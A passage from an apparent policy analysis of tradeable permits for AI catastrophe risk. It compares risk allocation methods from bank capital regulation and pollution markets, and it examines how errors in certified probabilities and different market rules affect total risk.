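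| Banking system | Equal capital ratios | Equal Shapley shares | Least total capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks differ only in how exposed they are to a shared risk | 4.0% of assets | 3.8% | 3.78% |
| Large banks are less exposed, small banks more | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

Equal Shapley shares came close to the cheapest solution in the first system but cost more than equal capital ratios in the second.

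A fund to compensate victims would need another basis for its charges. Tarashev and colleagues point out that a fair insurance premium reflects the payments a bank is expected to cause, which can differ greatly from its contribution to risk. In one of their examples, the insured loss occurs when two large banks fail, so small banks would pay no premium, even though the Shapley method attributes 34 percent of the risk to them. If A, B and C would each do separate and equal damage, the fund should charge them equally, even though their effects on total risk differ.

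### When marginal charges add up

Banks often use a different kind of marginal charge, called Euler allocation. The bank calculates how fast its total risk would rise if a business line grew slightly, rather than removing the whole line, and multiplies that rate by the line's size. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, explains that these charges add up to total risk if multiplying the size of every line by the same factor also multiplies total risk by that factor, a property called homogeneity of degree 1.

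Standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary, has this property. Suppose a bank has two independent loan books whose profits have standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million. Their combined profit has a standard deviation of $5 million, because 3² + 4² = 5². The Euler charges are 3²/5 and 4²/5, or $1.8 million and $3.2 million, which add up to $5 million. Removing only the first book would lower the total by $1 million, and removing only the second would lower it by $2 million. Tasche shows that charges based on removing whole parts never exceed the Euler charges if the measure also rewards diversification.

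The probability of at least one catastrophe does not double when each system's probability doubles. Two independent systems at 20 percent each have a total risk of 36 percent. At 40 percent each, the total is 64 percent, not 72. The Euler charges at 20 percent are 16 points each, which add up to 32, four short of the total. At 1 percent each, the charges add up to 1.98 points and the total is 1.99, so the shortfall almost disappears when risks are small and independent.

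When systems share weaknesses, the charges nearly add up to total risk if the regulator attaches them to causes instead of developers. The example has four causes: the weakness A and B share (0.8 points), their separate faults (0.2 each) and C's fault (1.0). These sum to 2.2 points, and doubling all four would almost double total risk. The charge for the shared weakness must still be divided between A's and B's developers. The Euler method doesn't determine how to divide it, but the Shapley method splits it equally.

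A regulator could also make the marginal contributions add up to the total by scaling them all by the same factor. This would assign 0.31 points each to A and B and 1.57 to C. It preserves the five-to-one rate between B and C, but it assigns C more than its system's entire 1 percent risk. Tasche warns that contributions rescaled in this way generally lose the main advantage of Euler allocation. Under Euler allocation, a bank can improve its return for the risk it takes by slightly expanding any business that earns more per unit of assigned risk than the bank does overall.

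### How bank regulators set a charge for each loan

Bank regulators have faced the same choice between a simple charge for each item and one that depends on everything else the bank holds. The first international capital agreement, the 1988 Basel Accord, required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of an ordinary business loan, whether the borrower was strong or weak. Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, describes how banks responded by moving low-risk loans off their books and keeping riskier ones, which required no more capital.

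The next agreement, Basel II, based the charge on each loan's own risk, regardless of the bank's other loans. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that a charge based on the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with less diversified ones.

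Gordy shows when such a simple charge is correct. The usual banking standard requires enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst years, such as one in 1,000. A loan's contribution to that requirement is independent of the other loans only if one common factor, such as the state of the economy, is the only reason that borrowers default together, and no loan is more than a tiny share of the portfolio.

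In Gordy's example, a borrower has a 2 percent chance of default in a recession, 1 percent in an ordinary year and 0.4 percent in a boom. If a bank has thousands of these small loans, borrowers' individual luck averages out, and about 2 percent of them default in a recession. If the bank recovers nothing from defaults, it needs to hold two cents for each dollar lent to survive the recession. Because the state of the economy is the only risk the loans share, a recession is the bad case for every loan, so the bank can work out each loan's charge separately and add them up.

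This fails when there are several factors. Suppose a bank lends to oil producers, which do badly when oil is cheap, and to airlines, which do badly when it is expensive. Another loan to a producer worsens the bank's worst case if most of its borrowers are producers, but not if most are airlines, so the right charge depends on the loans the bank already has.

The condition that every item be small clearly doesn't hold when there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If five systems each account for a fifth of the summed risk, adding or removing one changes the calculation for all the others. The single-factor condition probably doesn't hold either, because a contractor's mistake, a flaw in a shared base model and a new method of misuse could each affect a different group of developers.

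Gordy found a simple correction for banks with too few loans, but none for cases with several common factors. The correction for too few loans also has limits. Tarashev and colleagues tested a later version of it on hypothetical banking systems, each split into two groups of banks.

| Banking system | First group's share of risk | Share according to the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 banks of equal size | 33% | 34% |
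| 10 banks of equal size | 39% | 35% |
| 24 banks of unequal size | 5% | 15% |

The AI industry looks more like the last two rows than the first.

Even with thousands of small AI systems whose risks share one common cause, a regulator could not set a fixed charge for each system's effect on total risk. Total risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe, so it doesn't rise with each further catastrophe the way a bank's losses rise with each default. In an invented example, one year in 100 is dangerous, and in such a year each system independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Other years carry no danger. The first 100 systems create a total risk of 0.63 percent, but the next 100 add only 0.23 percentage points, because in many dangerous years one of the first 100 would already have caused a catastrophe.

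Gordy found that even when both conditions hold, whether separate charges add up correctly depends on the measure of risk. He also tried a standard that limits the average loss beyond a bank's capital, which is what a deposit insurer would care about. Under that standard, separate charges for an equal mix of loans rated A and B overstate the capital needed by 16 percent.

### Adding other developers' reactions

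The exchange rate can include interaction if both effects count what other developers do in response. Let *g*<sub>buyer</sub> be the extra risk that others take for each point the buyer gains, and *g*<sub>seller</sub> the risk they shed for each point the seller gives up. The rate becomes

*r* = (*m*<sub>buyer</sub> + *g*<sub>buyer</sub>) / (*m*<sub>seller</sub> + *g*<sub>seller</sub>).

In the earlier example where C cut its testing, C added 0.3 points of risk after B gained 0.5, so *g*<sub>buyer</sub> is 0.6. With small independent risks, both *m*'s are about 1, and the rate is 1.6 if nobody responds to the seller. If others' risk falls by 0.2 points for every point the seller gives up, the rate drops to 1.6/1.2, or about 1.33. If C instead becomes more cautious and its risk falls by 0.2 points, *g*<sub>buyer</sub> is −0.4, and the rate is 0.6 if nobody responds to the seller. Race models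 differ on which way rivals will respond, so a regulator might not know whether the rate should be above or below one.

Sometimes no exchange rate works. In the example where C's system repaired software flaws, C's exit left the sum of the risks unchanged, so the fraction's denominator is zero. C could surrender its whole certificate without making room for any risk elsewhere. If A and B depended more on the repairs, C's exit would raise total risk.

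Shapley shares could in principle include such effects too, but the regulator would have to estimate how each developer would behave in every possible group of competitors. Tarashev and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by assuming that a bank's losses do not depend on which other banks exist, though they acknowledge that loans between banks can spread failures.

### Weighting by severity

Regulators already combine probability and severity for the largest banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* multiplies the harm a bank's failure would cause by the probability that it fails. The surcharge is meant to reduce a very large bank's expected harm to that of a smaller reference bank. If the large bank's failure would do twice as much harm, it must hold enough extra capital to halve its probability of failure.

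For AI systems with small, independent risks, the exchange rate would be the expected harm from a catastrophe caused by the buyer's system divided by the expected harm from one caused by the seller's. If a catastrophe caused by the buyer's system would kill twice as many people on average, the seller must give up two percentage points of catastrophe probability for each point the buyer gains.

The exchange rate can depend heavily on which harm is held constant. In the earlier example, a catastrophe from the biological system was ten times as likely to kill more than a million people as one from the cyberattack system. To hold the risk of a million deaths constant, the cyber developer must give up ten percentage points of catastrophe risk for every point the biological developer gains. If the biological developer instead gave up its 0.5 points, the cyber developer could gain five. The risk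 of a million deaths would still be 0.11 percent, but the summed risk of incidents with more than 50 deaths would rise from 1.0 to 5.5 percent.

The Federal Reserve had much better data for its calculation than an AI regulator would have. It estimated the link between capital and failure from the profits and losses of the 50 largest US bank holding companies between 1987 and 2014. Under its formula, halving a bank's probability of failure takes extra capital equal to about 1.5 percent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. No comparable record links safety work to the probability of an AI catastrophe.

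The weights for banks are still open to dispute. The Federal Reserve scores banks on features such as size and links to other institutions, and assumes that doubling the score doubles the harm. It concedes that harm probably grows faster than the score, which would make its surcharges too low. Jiron, Passmore and Werman, in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, propose new ways to estimate the probability of failure, choose the reference bank and measure the harm.

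Severity weights also have to account for several failures in the same year. The regulator can give each combination of failures a weight, multiply it by the combination's probability and add up the results. It then calculates the exchange rate from each system's effect on this sum. The table shows the calculation for B's exit and sale to C, with a weight of 1 for a single failure.

| Harm when two systems fail in the same year | Reduction from B's exit | Points B gives up for each point C gains |
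|---|---|---|
| The same as one failure | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1.25 times one failure | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Twice one failure | 1.0 | 1 |
| Three times one failure | 1.8 | 0.56 |

One-for-one trading is right in the third row, where each failure does the same harm regardless of the others. In the last row, B's exit reduces total risk by more than the figure on its certificate, because it prevents many of the cases where two disasters strike in the same year.

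## Errors in certified probabilities

Every exchange rate so far depends on the regulator's certified probabilities. The fourth premise allows these to be wrong, as long as each system's true probability is the same multiple, *k*, of its certified one. If *k* differs between systems, developers whose risk the regulator has underestimated can do more with each permit, so they tend to buy more of the permits.

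### Why permits flow to underestimated systems

Suppose A and B each run a system with a true 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The regulator certifies A's system at 3 percent and B's at a third of 1 percent. The certified probabilities add up to 3.33 percentage points and the true ones to 2, so the regulator is cautious overall.

At the earlier price of $30 million for 0.1 points, A's permits are worth $900 million and B's $100 million. If each system earns $500 million a year, A gains by shutting down its system and selling its permits, and B gains by buying them. A's 3 points allow B to run nine more systems like its first. The certified risk is still 3.33 points, but the true probabilities now add up to 10 percent.

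Nobody has cheated, and A's system was no more dangerous than B's. Since *k* is a third for A and 3 for B, nine points of A's certified probability should trade for one of B's. At that rate, A's exit would make room for only one more of B's systems. If B's ten systems share weaknesses, total risk could be well below 10 percent, but the expected number of failures would still be five times what it was before the trade.

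The example assumes that B has profitable uses for ten systems. If B had only three profitable uses, the true sum would stop at 3 percent. The example also assumes that the regulator repeats its mistake for every new system and doesn't correct it during the year. If the regulator recertified B's design at 1 percent, B would have to close seven systems or buy more permits.

Developers are unlikely to report that a certificate is too low, as B's is, because they gain only by proving that one is too high, as A's is. Even an accurate correction can raise the total risk. If A proves that its true risk is 1 percent and sells the 2 points this frees to B, B can add six systems, and the true sum rises to 8 percent. The regulator could prevent this by cancelling the freed permits.

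### The optimizer's curse

The same problem arises when errors are small and random. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who always choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. An option can look best because it is good or because its estimate is too favourable.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors. The highest of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high.

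In a permit market, the most attractive system is the one with the lowest certified probability of catastrophe relative to its earnings. Suppose a developer submits ten designs, each with a true risk of 1 percent, and the certified probabilities vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten will be about 0.54 percent on average, so a developer that releases that design needs only about half the permits its true risk requires.

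The lowest certificate cannot exceed the certificate of the truly safest design, which on average equals that design's true risk. The chosen design, which has the lowest certificate, is at least as risky as the truly safest one. On average, therefore, its certificate is equal to or below its true risk.

The bias shrinks if the designs differ greatly in safety, because the design with the lowest certified probability is then usually the safest. It also shrinks if the errors are positively correlated. If every certified probability is too low by the same proportion, the developer still chooses the right design, and the fourth premise holds.

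Smith and Winkler proposed correcting each estimate by combining it with what the analyst expected beforehand. If systems have an average risk of 1 percent and half the variance in certified probabilities is error, the regulator should move each probability halfway towards the average, so 0.4 percent becomes 0.7 percent. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the necessary distributions. For AI catastrophes, there is no past record from which to estimate them.

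### Permits for emissions nobody measures

Santiago, Chile, created a permit market with a similar weakness. It covers about 600 boilers, ovens and other sources of soot and dust that are too small to monitor continuously. Inspectors can check the equipment but not how many hours it runs, so each source needs permits for the most it could emit.

In a hypothetical example, two boilers could each emit 10 kilograms a day, and each owner holds permits for that amount. The first boiler runs a fifth of the time and the second nine-tenths, so together they actually emit 11 kilograms a day. The first owner fits a filter that halves the boiler's emissions and sells five permits to the second owner, who expands the other boiler by half. The permits still total 20 kilograms a day, but actual emissions rise to 14.5.

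Montero (2005), in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*, compares this kind of market with a uniform standard. A firm's emissions are (1 − *x*)*q*, where *q* is its output and *x* is the share of pollution its equipment removes. The regulator sees *x* but not *q*. Trading never costs more than the standard, but it can lead to higher emissions if the firms that produce the most also have the highest cleanup costs, or if cleaning up makes production more expensive, so that cleaner firms produce less than dirtier ones.

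An AI regulator could face the first situation if it can check a system's safeguards but not how people use it. If the most heavily used systems are also the hardest to make safe, their developers will buy permits from developers of systems that few people use.

Montero points out that basing permits on the highest possible emissions does not solve the problem, because the choice of measure is arbitrary if the regulator adjusts the number of permits to match. He also considers combining trading with a minimum standard for every firm. In one numerical case, trading alone left society 8 percent worse off than the standard alone, while the combination left it 2.6 percent better off. In many other cases, adding the standard to trading brought no benefit.

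### The chance that the assessment is wrong

An assessment can also contain a mistake that its own margin of error does not cover. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

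P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

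A certified probability can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the model built on it or in the calculations. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Before the first atomic bomb test, calculations had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because any one model of the explosion predicts either that the atmosphere ignites or that it does not. The uncertainty was therefore about whether the physicists had the right model.

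Published science gives a rough idea of how common flaws are. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which put the probability of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument. Other researchers found a flaw after the collider had run for five years, although their corrected estimate was lower.

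A flaw could therefore mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction matters much less for large estimates, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But a permit market divides the risk among many systems and rewards low certificates. The table assumes that each assessment has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and that a system with a flawed assessment has a 5 percent risk. (Both figures are invented.)

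| Certified probability | Probability allowing for a flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 51 |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0.95% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 |

The lowest certified probabilities understate the risk by the largest factor. If a developer closes a system certified at 0.5 percent and sells its permits to developers of five new systems certified at 0.1 percent each, the certified total stays at 0.5 percent. Allowing for flaws in the certification, the total risk rises from 0.95 to 2.95 percent.

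When one assessment method produces every certificate, a flaw in it affects all the developers at once. If ten systems are each certified at 0.1 percent and the chances of a flaw are the same as in the table, their true probabilities add up to 5.9 percent on average, whether or not the systems share a method. Typically about one of ten independent methods is flawed, whereas with a shared method the sum is 1 percent nine times out of ten and 50 percent otherwise.

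A shared flaw satisfies the fourth premise only if it distorts every certified probability in the same proportion. Suppose the certification method leaves out how easily users can remove safeguards from models they download. It would then underestimate the probability of catastrophe from downloadable models but not from those that stay on the developer's servers, and trading would move permits to the downloadable ones.

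### Methods and ranges for AI catastrophes

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe differ widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 percent. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

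Spread evenly over the years, the tournament medians come to about 0.04 percent a year for the experts and 0.005 percent for the superforecasters. The MIT survey's 10 percent within five years comes to 2.1 percent a year for a single type of risk. Much of the gap between the survey and the tournament reflects different definitions of a catastrophe. But the two tournament medians refer to the same event and differ by a factor of eight. If one developer's assessors thought like the experts and another's like the superforecasters, a one-for-one trade between the developers could be off by a factor of eight.

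In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a yearly survey of experts and developers to set the fees in a compulsory government insurance scheme. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This can reward honesty without waiting for a catastrophe to show who was right. The government could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee, which would remove the most obvious reason to understate the risk.

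The method compares experts with each other, so it doesn't penalize them for a mistake they all share. This gap matters for permits. Trout also acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Surveys are also of little use for dangers that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Their precedent is a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

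The model behind the proposal divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two groups. When people write scenarios, they move events from the third group to the second, where underwriters can give them a probability.

A catastrophe probability certified from scenarios omits any scenario its writers didn't think of. They are likely to miss more scenarios for an unfamiliar kind of system than for a familiar one. The unfamiliar system could therefore be certified at a low probability because people understand it poorly, and trading would steer permits towards it.

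### Uncertainty ratios in water-quality trading

When a sewage plant pays a farm to cut water pollution on its behalf, most programmes require the farm to cut more than one pound for each pound the plant adds. This is regulators' standard response to weak evidence. Operators can measure the plant's pollution at its discharge pipe, but fertiliser washes off a farm in amounts that depend on the weather and are hard to measure.

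Malik, Letson and Crutchfield (1993), in *Point/Nonpoint Source Trading of Pollution Abatement*, find that the best trading ratio depends on the uncertainty about farm pollution and the relative cost of enforcing cuts at each source. They also find that uncertainty does not set a minimum for the ratio. Later work, including papers by Richard Horan and James Shortle, supports ratios above or below one, depending on how trading changes the uncertainty.

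An invented example shows how the ratio can fall below one. A plant discharges 10 tons a year, and a farm discharges nothing in dry years and 20 tons in wet ones, which are equally common. Damage is the square of the total, so it averages 500. One more ton a year from the plant raises the average damage to 541. If the farm cuts its wet-year runoff to 18 tons, its average discharge falls by one ton and the average damage falls from 500 to 442. The farm's cut is worth more because it comes in wet years, when pollution is worst, so the farm needs to cut its average by only about 0.7 tons for each ton the plant adds. If the farm instead adopted a method that might not work, the right ratio could be above one.

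A developer that withdraws a poorly understood system removes both its risk and the uncertainty about that risk, whereas adding an untested safeguard may remove neither.

A regulator concerned only with the probability of catastrophe has less reason to penalise uncertainty itself. A system whose true risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percent has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same as a system whose risk is known to be 1 percent. But if the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 percent, the chance is about 5 percent. An assessor who picks 1 percent because it is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher would understate the risk by a factor of about five.

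### Upper bounds, surcharges and independent assessors

One remedy is to certify each system at the highest probability it could plausibly have. If these upper bounds are correct, the true total stays under the cap, but trades can still raise it. Suppose operators A and B each run one system with a true risk of 1 percent, certified at 3 percent for A and 1 percent for B. If A shuts down its system and sells its 3 points of permits to B, which uses them to run three more systems like its first, the true sum doubles from 2 to 4 percent while the permits still total 4 points.

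The bounds may also be wrong. If each bound has an independent 5 percent chance of being too low, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 is too low. Trading will tend to move permits to the system with that bound. Cautious assumptions don't help if the argument for a bound is flawed, which is why Ord and colleagues consider conservative estimates insufficient.

A second remedy is to charge developers more when their evidence is weaker. In the first example, tripling B's certified probability would raise it to the correct 1 percent. If better tests then persuaded the regulator to cut the multiplier from 3 to 1.5, B would need half a percentage point less in permits, saving $150 million, so developers would have a reason to pay for better evidence. But the regulator has to notice that the evidence is weak, and a detailed assessment with a hidden flaw would escape the surcharge.

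Both remedies, the high bound and the surcharge, can backfire when they apply to the seller, because a developer that must hold more permits has more to sell when it shuts down its system. The regulator could instead credit sellers with the low end of the plausible range and require buyers to hold permits for the high end. If every system's range ran from a third of 1 percent to 3 percent, a seller would have to shut down nine systems to make room for one. Few trades would take place, and most of the savings would disappear.

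Averaging the figures of several assessors reduces the errors. If four assessors with independent errors examine each of the ten designs, averaging halves the standard deviation of the error to 0.15 percentage points. The lowest of the ten certified probabilities is then 0.77 percent on average, instead of 0.54 percent. All four must assess every system, because giving each developer a different assessor would create the differences in error that trading exploits. Letting developers choose their assessors would also encourage them to look for the most lenient.

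Independent arguments also protect against flaws. Suppose two assessors use different methods to show that a system's risk is 0.1 percent, and the figure holds if either argument is sound. If each argument has an independent 10 percent chance of a flaw, there is only a 1 percent chance that both fail, and the full probability drops from 0.59 to 0.15 percent. If half of each argument's chance of a flaw comes from a shared source, the full probability drops only to 0.36 percent. Independence may be hard to find, since four developers in the Irregular case had all relied on the same contractor.

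## Market rules that could apply the exchange rates

An exchange rate protects the public only if the market's rules require traders to use it, though a simpler rule could do the same job. The three-system example can test both kinds of rule. A and B share a weakness and C is independent, so total risk is 2.2 percent even though the certified probabilities add up to 3 percent. Suppose the regulator considers 2.2 percent the most the public should bear. Under one-for-one trading, total risk would rise to 3.0 percent if B left and sold to C, but fall to 1.4 percent if C left and sold to A. A good rule would block or shrink the sale to C and allow the sale to A.

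### A single pool with a cautious cap

The regulator could keep one-for-one trading and issue only 2.2 points of permits. By the union bound, no trade could then breach the limit, as long as the certified probabilities aren't too low and no developer raises another's risk. But A, B and C would first have to cut the sum of their certified probabilities by 0.8 points, although total risk is already acceptable. At the earlier price of $30 million for each 0.1 points, permits for 0.8 points are worth $240 million.

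Tietenberg describes three programmes that used a single pool because special circumstances seemed to make location unimportant. Modelling for the US sulphur dioxide market predicted that emissions would fall where cuts were most needed. This proved too optimistic, since trading moved emissions towards more populated regions. When American refineries traded rights to put lead in petrol, shared pipelines mixed petrol from different refineries and evened out its lead content. In Santiago, the required cuts were so large that any shifts caused by trading would be comparatively small.

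Even without such circumstances, a more elaborate market may save little. *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (Hahn, 1981) simulated a market for sulphur oxides in Los Angeles. Replacing the single pool with separate markets for 17 receptors reduced costs by at most 4 percent. The simulation used yearly average pollution and the existing pattern of industry, and Hahn warns that changing either might change the result.

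### Groups of systems that share a cause

A regulator could instead group systems by what they have in common, allow one-for-one trades within each group and set fixed exchange rates between groups. Suppliers are an obvious basis for these groups. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) warns that failures could cascade across industries because many companies build on the same foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models).

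In the example, A and B form one group and C forms another, and permits trade between the groups at the five-to-one rate derived earlier. At that rate, developers can close systems and sell the permits in any order without raising total risk above 2.2 percent, because the shared weakness adds at most 0.8 percentage points, no matter how many systems have it.

The fixed rate fails when a developer removes only part of its system's risk. If B alone guards against the shared weakness, total risk doesn't change, but C could use the 0.8 points of permits this frees to add 0.16 points of risk of its own. Total risk would then rise to about 2.4 percent. Developers could also choose their group to get a better rate. C might license A's base model for some minor function and claim to belong to the A–B group. Its one point of permits would then cover five independent systems instead of one, and total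 risk would rise to about 6 percent.

Regulators have sometimes set crude exchange rates based on distance. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a company had to offset each ton of new pollution with 1.1 tons if the seller was within two miles, 1.2 tons up to 15 miles and 2 tons beyond that. Tietenberg considers such ratios a way to create small trading zones, far from the rates that would minimise costs. The ratios also ignore the direction of a trade, so a similar surcharge on trades between AI groups would discourage C's helpful sale to A as much as B's harmful sale to C.

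A one-way rule would be better. In the north-eastern United States, where wind carries ozone up the coast, a company could buy offsets only from sellers in areas with an equal or worse ozone problem, and only if the sellers' emissions had contributed to ozone in the company's own area. An AI regulator could allow one-for-one sales into a group with a shared weakness but not out of it. This would permit C's sale to A and block B's sale to C. The regulator would not have to estimate how much risk the weakness causes. However, developers can belong to several groups at once, for example if they share a testing contractor but use different base models.

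### A separate cap for each pathway

Capping each pathway separately resembles the pollution systems with a limit at every receptor. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies a related idea to single developers, treating a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to divide among capabilities. A company that concentrates on coding, for example, might allocate more to cyber misuse. Under public caps, however, a developer would have to buy permits for a pathway before shifting risk to it.

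The next table splits the example's certified probabilities by pathway, in percentage points. A's and B's shared weakness accounts for all their cyberattack risk. (The split and the caps are invented.)

| | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| All three systems | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
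| Cap | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | |
| If B sells to C | **1.3** | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| If C sells to A | 0.3 | **2.4** | 0.3 | 3.0 |

If B closes and C uses B's permits to run a second system like its first, the summed risk stays at 3.0 points, but biological risk rises to 1.3 points and exceeds its cap. This is equivalent to a hot spot. The share of a developer's risk that comes from each pathway works like a transfer coefficient. C's share for biological misuse is 0.6 and B's is 0.1, so once that pathway is at its cap, B would have to give up six points for each point C gains.

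Pathway caps block this sale only because C's system is dangerous in a different way from B's. If C's main danger were also cyberattack, but through an unrelated weakness, the caps would allow the sale and total risk would still rise to 3.0 percent. The caps also block C's helpful sale to A. That sale would raise the certified cyberattack risk to 2.4 points, well above the cap, even though it would lower the true cyberattack risk from 0.9 to 0.8 percent, because all three remaining systems have the same weakness.

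Pathways can share causes too. Suppose there is a 0.3 percent chance that thieves steal a model and use it for both a biological attack and a cyberattack. This uses 0.3 points of the biological cap and 0.3 points of the cyber cap, but adds only 0.3 points to total risk. Developers could exploit such overlaps. For example, if hackers might use a system to break into a laboratory and release a virus, its developer would prefer to classify the risk under whichever pathway has cheaper permits.

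The parallel with receptors also fails because a catastrophe is a single event, whereas pollution is a concentration that people breathe every day. Each town needs its own pollution limit because cleaner air in one town does not help residents of another. The pathways to catastrophe, however, may all threaten the same people. If every catastrophe were equally bad, those people would gain nothing from a rule against shifting risk from cyberattack to biological misuse when total risk stayed the same. Separate caps for each pathway are useful mainly when the harms differ, as they would if biological disasters tended to kill far more people.

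The regulator would also need an overall cap, because the total could reach 3.6 points even if all three pathway caps were met. The US sulphur dioxide market also had two layers of limits. Power stations could buy permits from anywhere in the country but could not use them to breach local air-quality standards.

### Approval of each trade

An AI regulator could review trades one at a time, as in the offset system that Krupnick and colleagues proposed, but recalculate total risk instead of air quality. It would refuse B's one-for-one sale to C but let C gain 0.2 points, and it would approve C's sale to A.

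This is the only one of the five rules that could account for a shared weakness, a rival's likely reaction and a suspect certificate together. But it relies on the regulator's own model instead of the assumptions behind one-for-one trading, and that model may also be wrong. If B concealed that it used the same base model as A, B's exit would seem to remove a full point of risk, and the regulator would approve the sale that raises the total to 3.0 percent. Approval can also start a race to claim spare room. After C's sale to A, a newcomer could claim the remaining 0.8 points without paying anyone.

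The calculations may cost more than the trade saves. Under an earlier US programme, companies that wanted to trade with a distant plant usually had to model the effect on air quality, and Tietenberg notes that this expense could cancel the gain. Many trades avoided the requirement because they took place within one plant or between neighbouring plants. He finds that policymakers most often allow one-for-one trades but keep the right to forbid specific ones. An AI regulator could likewise exempt trades between A and B from the calculations, since replacing one of their systems with a copy of the other leaves total risk unchanged.

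### One-for-one trading with a ceiling on holdings

A regulator could also issue all 3 points and let them trade one-for-one, but forbid any developer from holding more than, say, 1.5 points. This would do little about the problem of shared weaknesses. C could buy only half of B's permits, but an independent newcomer could buy the rest, and total risk would still reach 3.0 percent. The limit would also stop A from buying all of C's permits, which is the sale that lowers total risk.

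The ceiling gives more protection against errors in certificates. Suppose B's true risk is three times its certified 1 percent, while A's and C's certificates are accurate. The true probabilities then add up to 5 percent. Without the ceiling, B could buy all the permits and run three systems, which would raise the sum to 9 percent. The ceiling would limit the sum to 6 percent. The regulator would have to know who controls each developer, because a company could otherwise evade the ceiling by buying permits through subsidiaries.

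The table compares the rules. All five need a common definition of catastrophe, at least within each pathway.

| Rule | What else must be true | What the regulator must know | How to game it | B sells to C | C sells to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pool of 2.2 points | Certificates are not too low, and trades don't raise rivals' risks | Each certified probability | Obtain a certificate that is too low | Allowed within the smaller pool | Allowed within the smaller pool |
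| Groups with fixed rates | As for the pool, and each group's systems have the same mix of shared and separate risk | Shared causes and their size | Join a group with cheaper permits | C gains 0.2 points, and total risk stays at 2.2% | Total risk stays at 2.2% |
| Pathway caps | As for the pool | Each certificate split by pathway | Reclassify a risk | Blocked | Blocked |
| Approval of each trade | The regulator's model is right | Shared causes, likely reactions and errors | Conceal a shared cause | C gains 0.2 points | Allowed, and total risk falls to 1.4% |
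| Ceiling of 1.5 points | Total risk is the sum, trades don't affect rivals, and errors are equal | Each certified probability and who controls each developer | Buy through subsidiaries | Half allowed | Half allowed |

### Few buyers and sellers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance against specific AI catastrophes that would apply to only a few frontier developers. A permit market for the same risks could be just as small. Six developers can form 15 trading pairs, but only three if the regulator splits them into groups of two and bans trade between groups. Krupnick and colleagues warn that markets with fewer traders are less competitive and have less certain prices. Exchange rates between groups would restore the other 12 pairs, but only if the regulator could calculate them.

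Small markets can still save money. Tietenberg cites a study of American power companies in which trading among the discharge points of a single plant reduced the cost of new sulphur rules by 30 to 60 percent. But a market can be too small to function. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) reports that a scheme for the Fox River in Wisconsin had only one documented trade, although the expected savings were large.

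A large trader can also influence the price. In Hahn's model, one firm takes into account how its trades affect the permit price, while all the others accept the price as given. The large firm reduces its pollution until

cost of its last cut = permit price + *b* × *s*,

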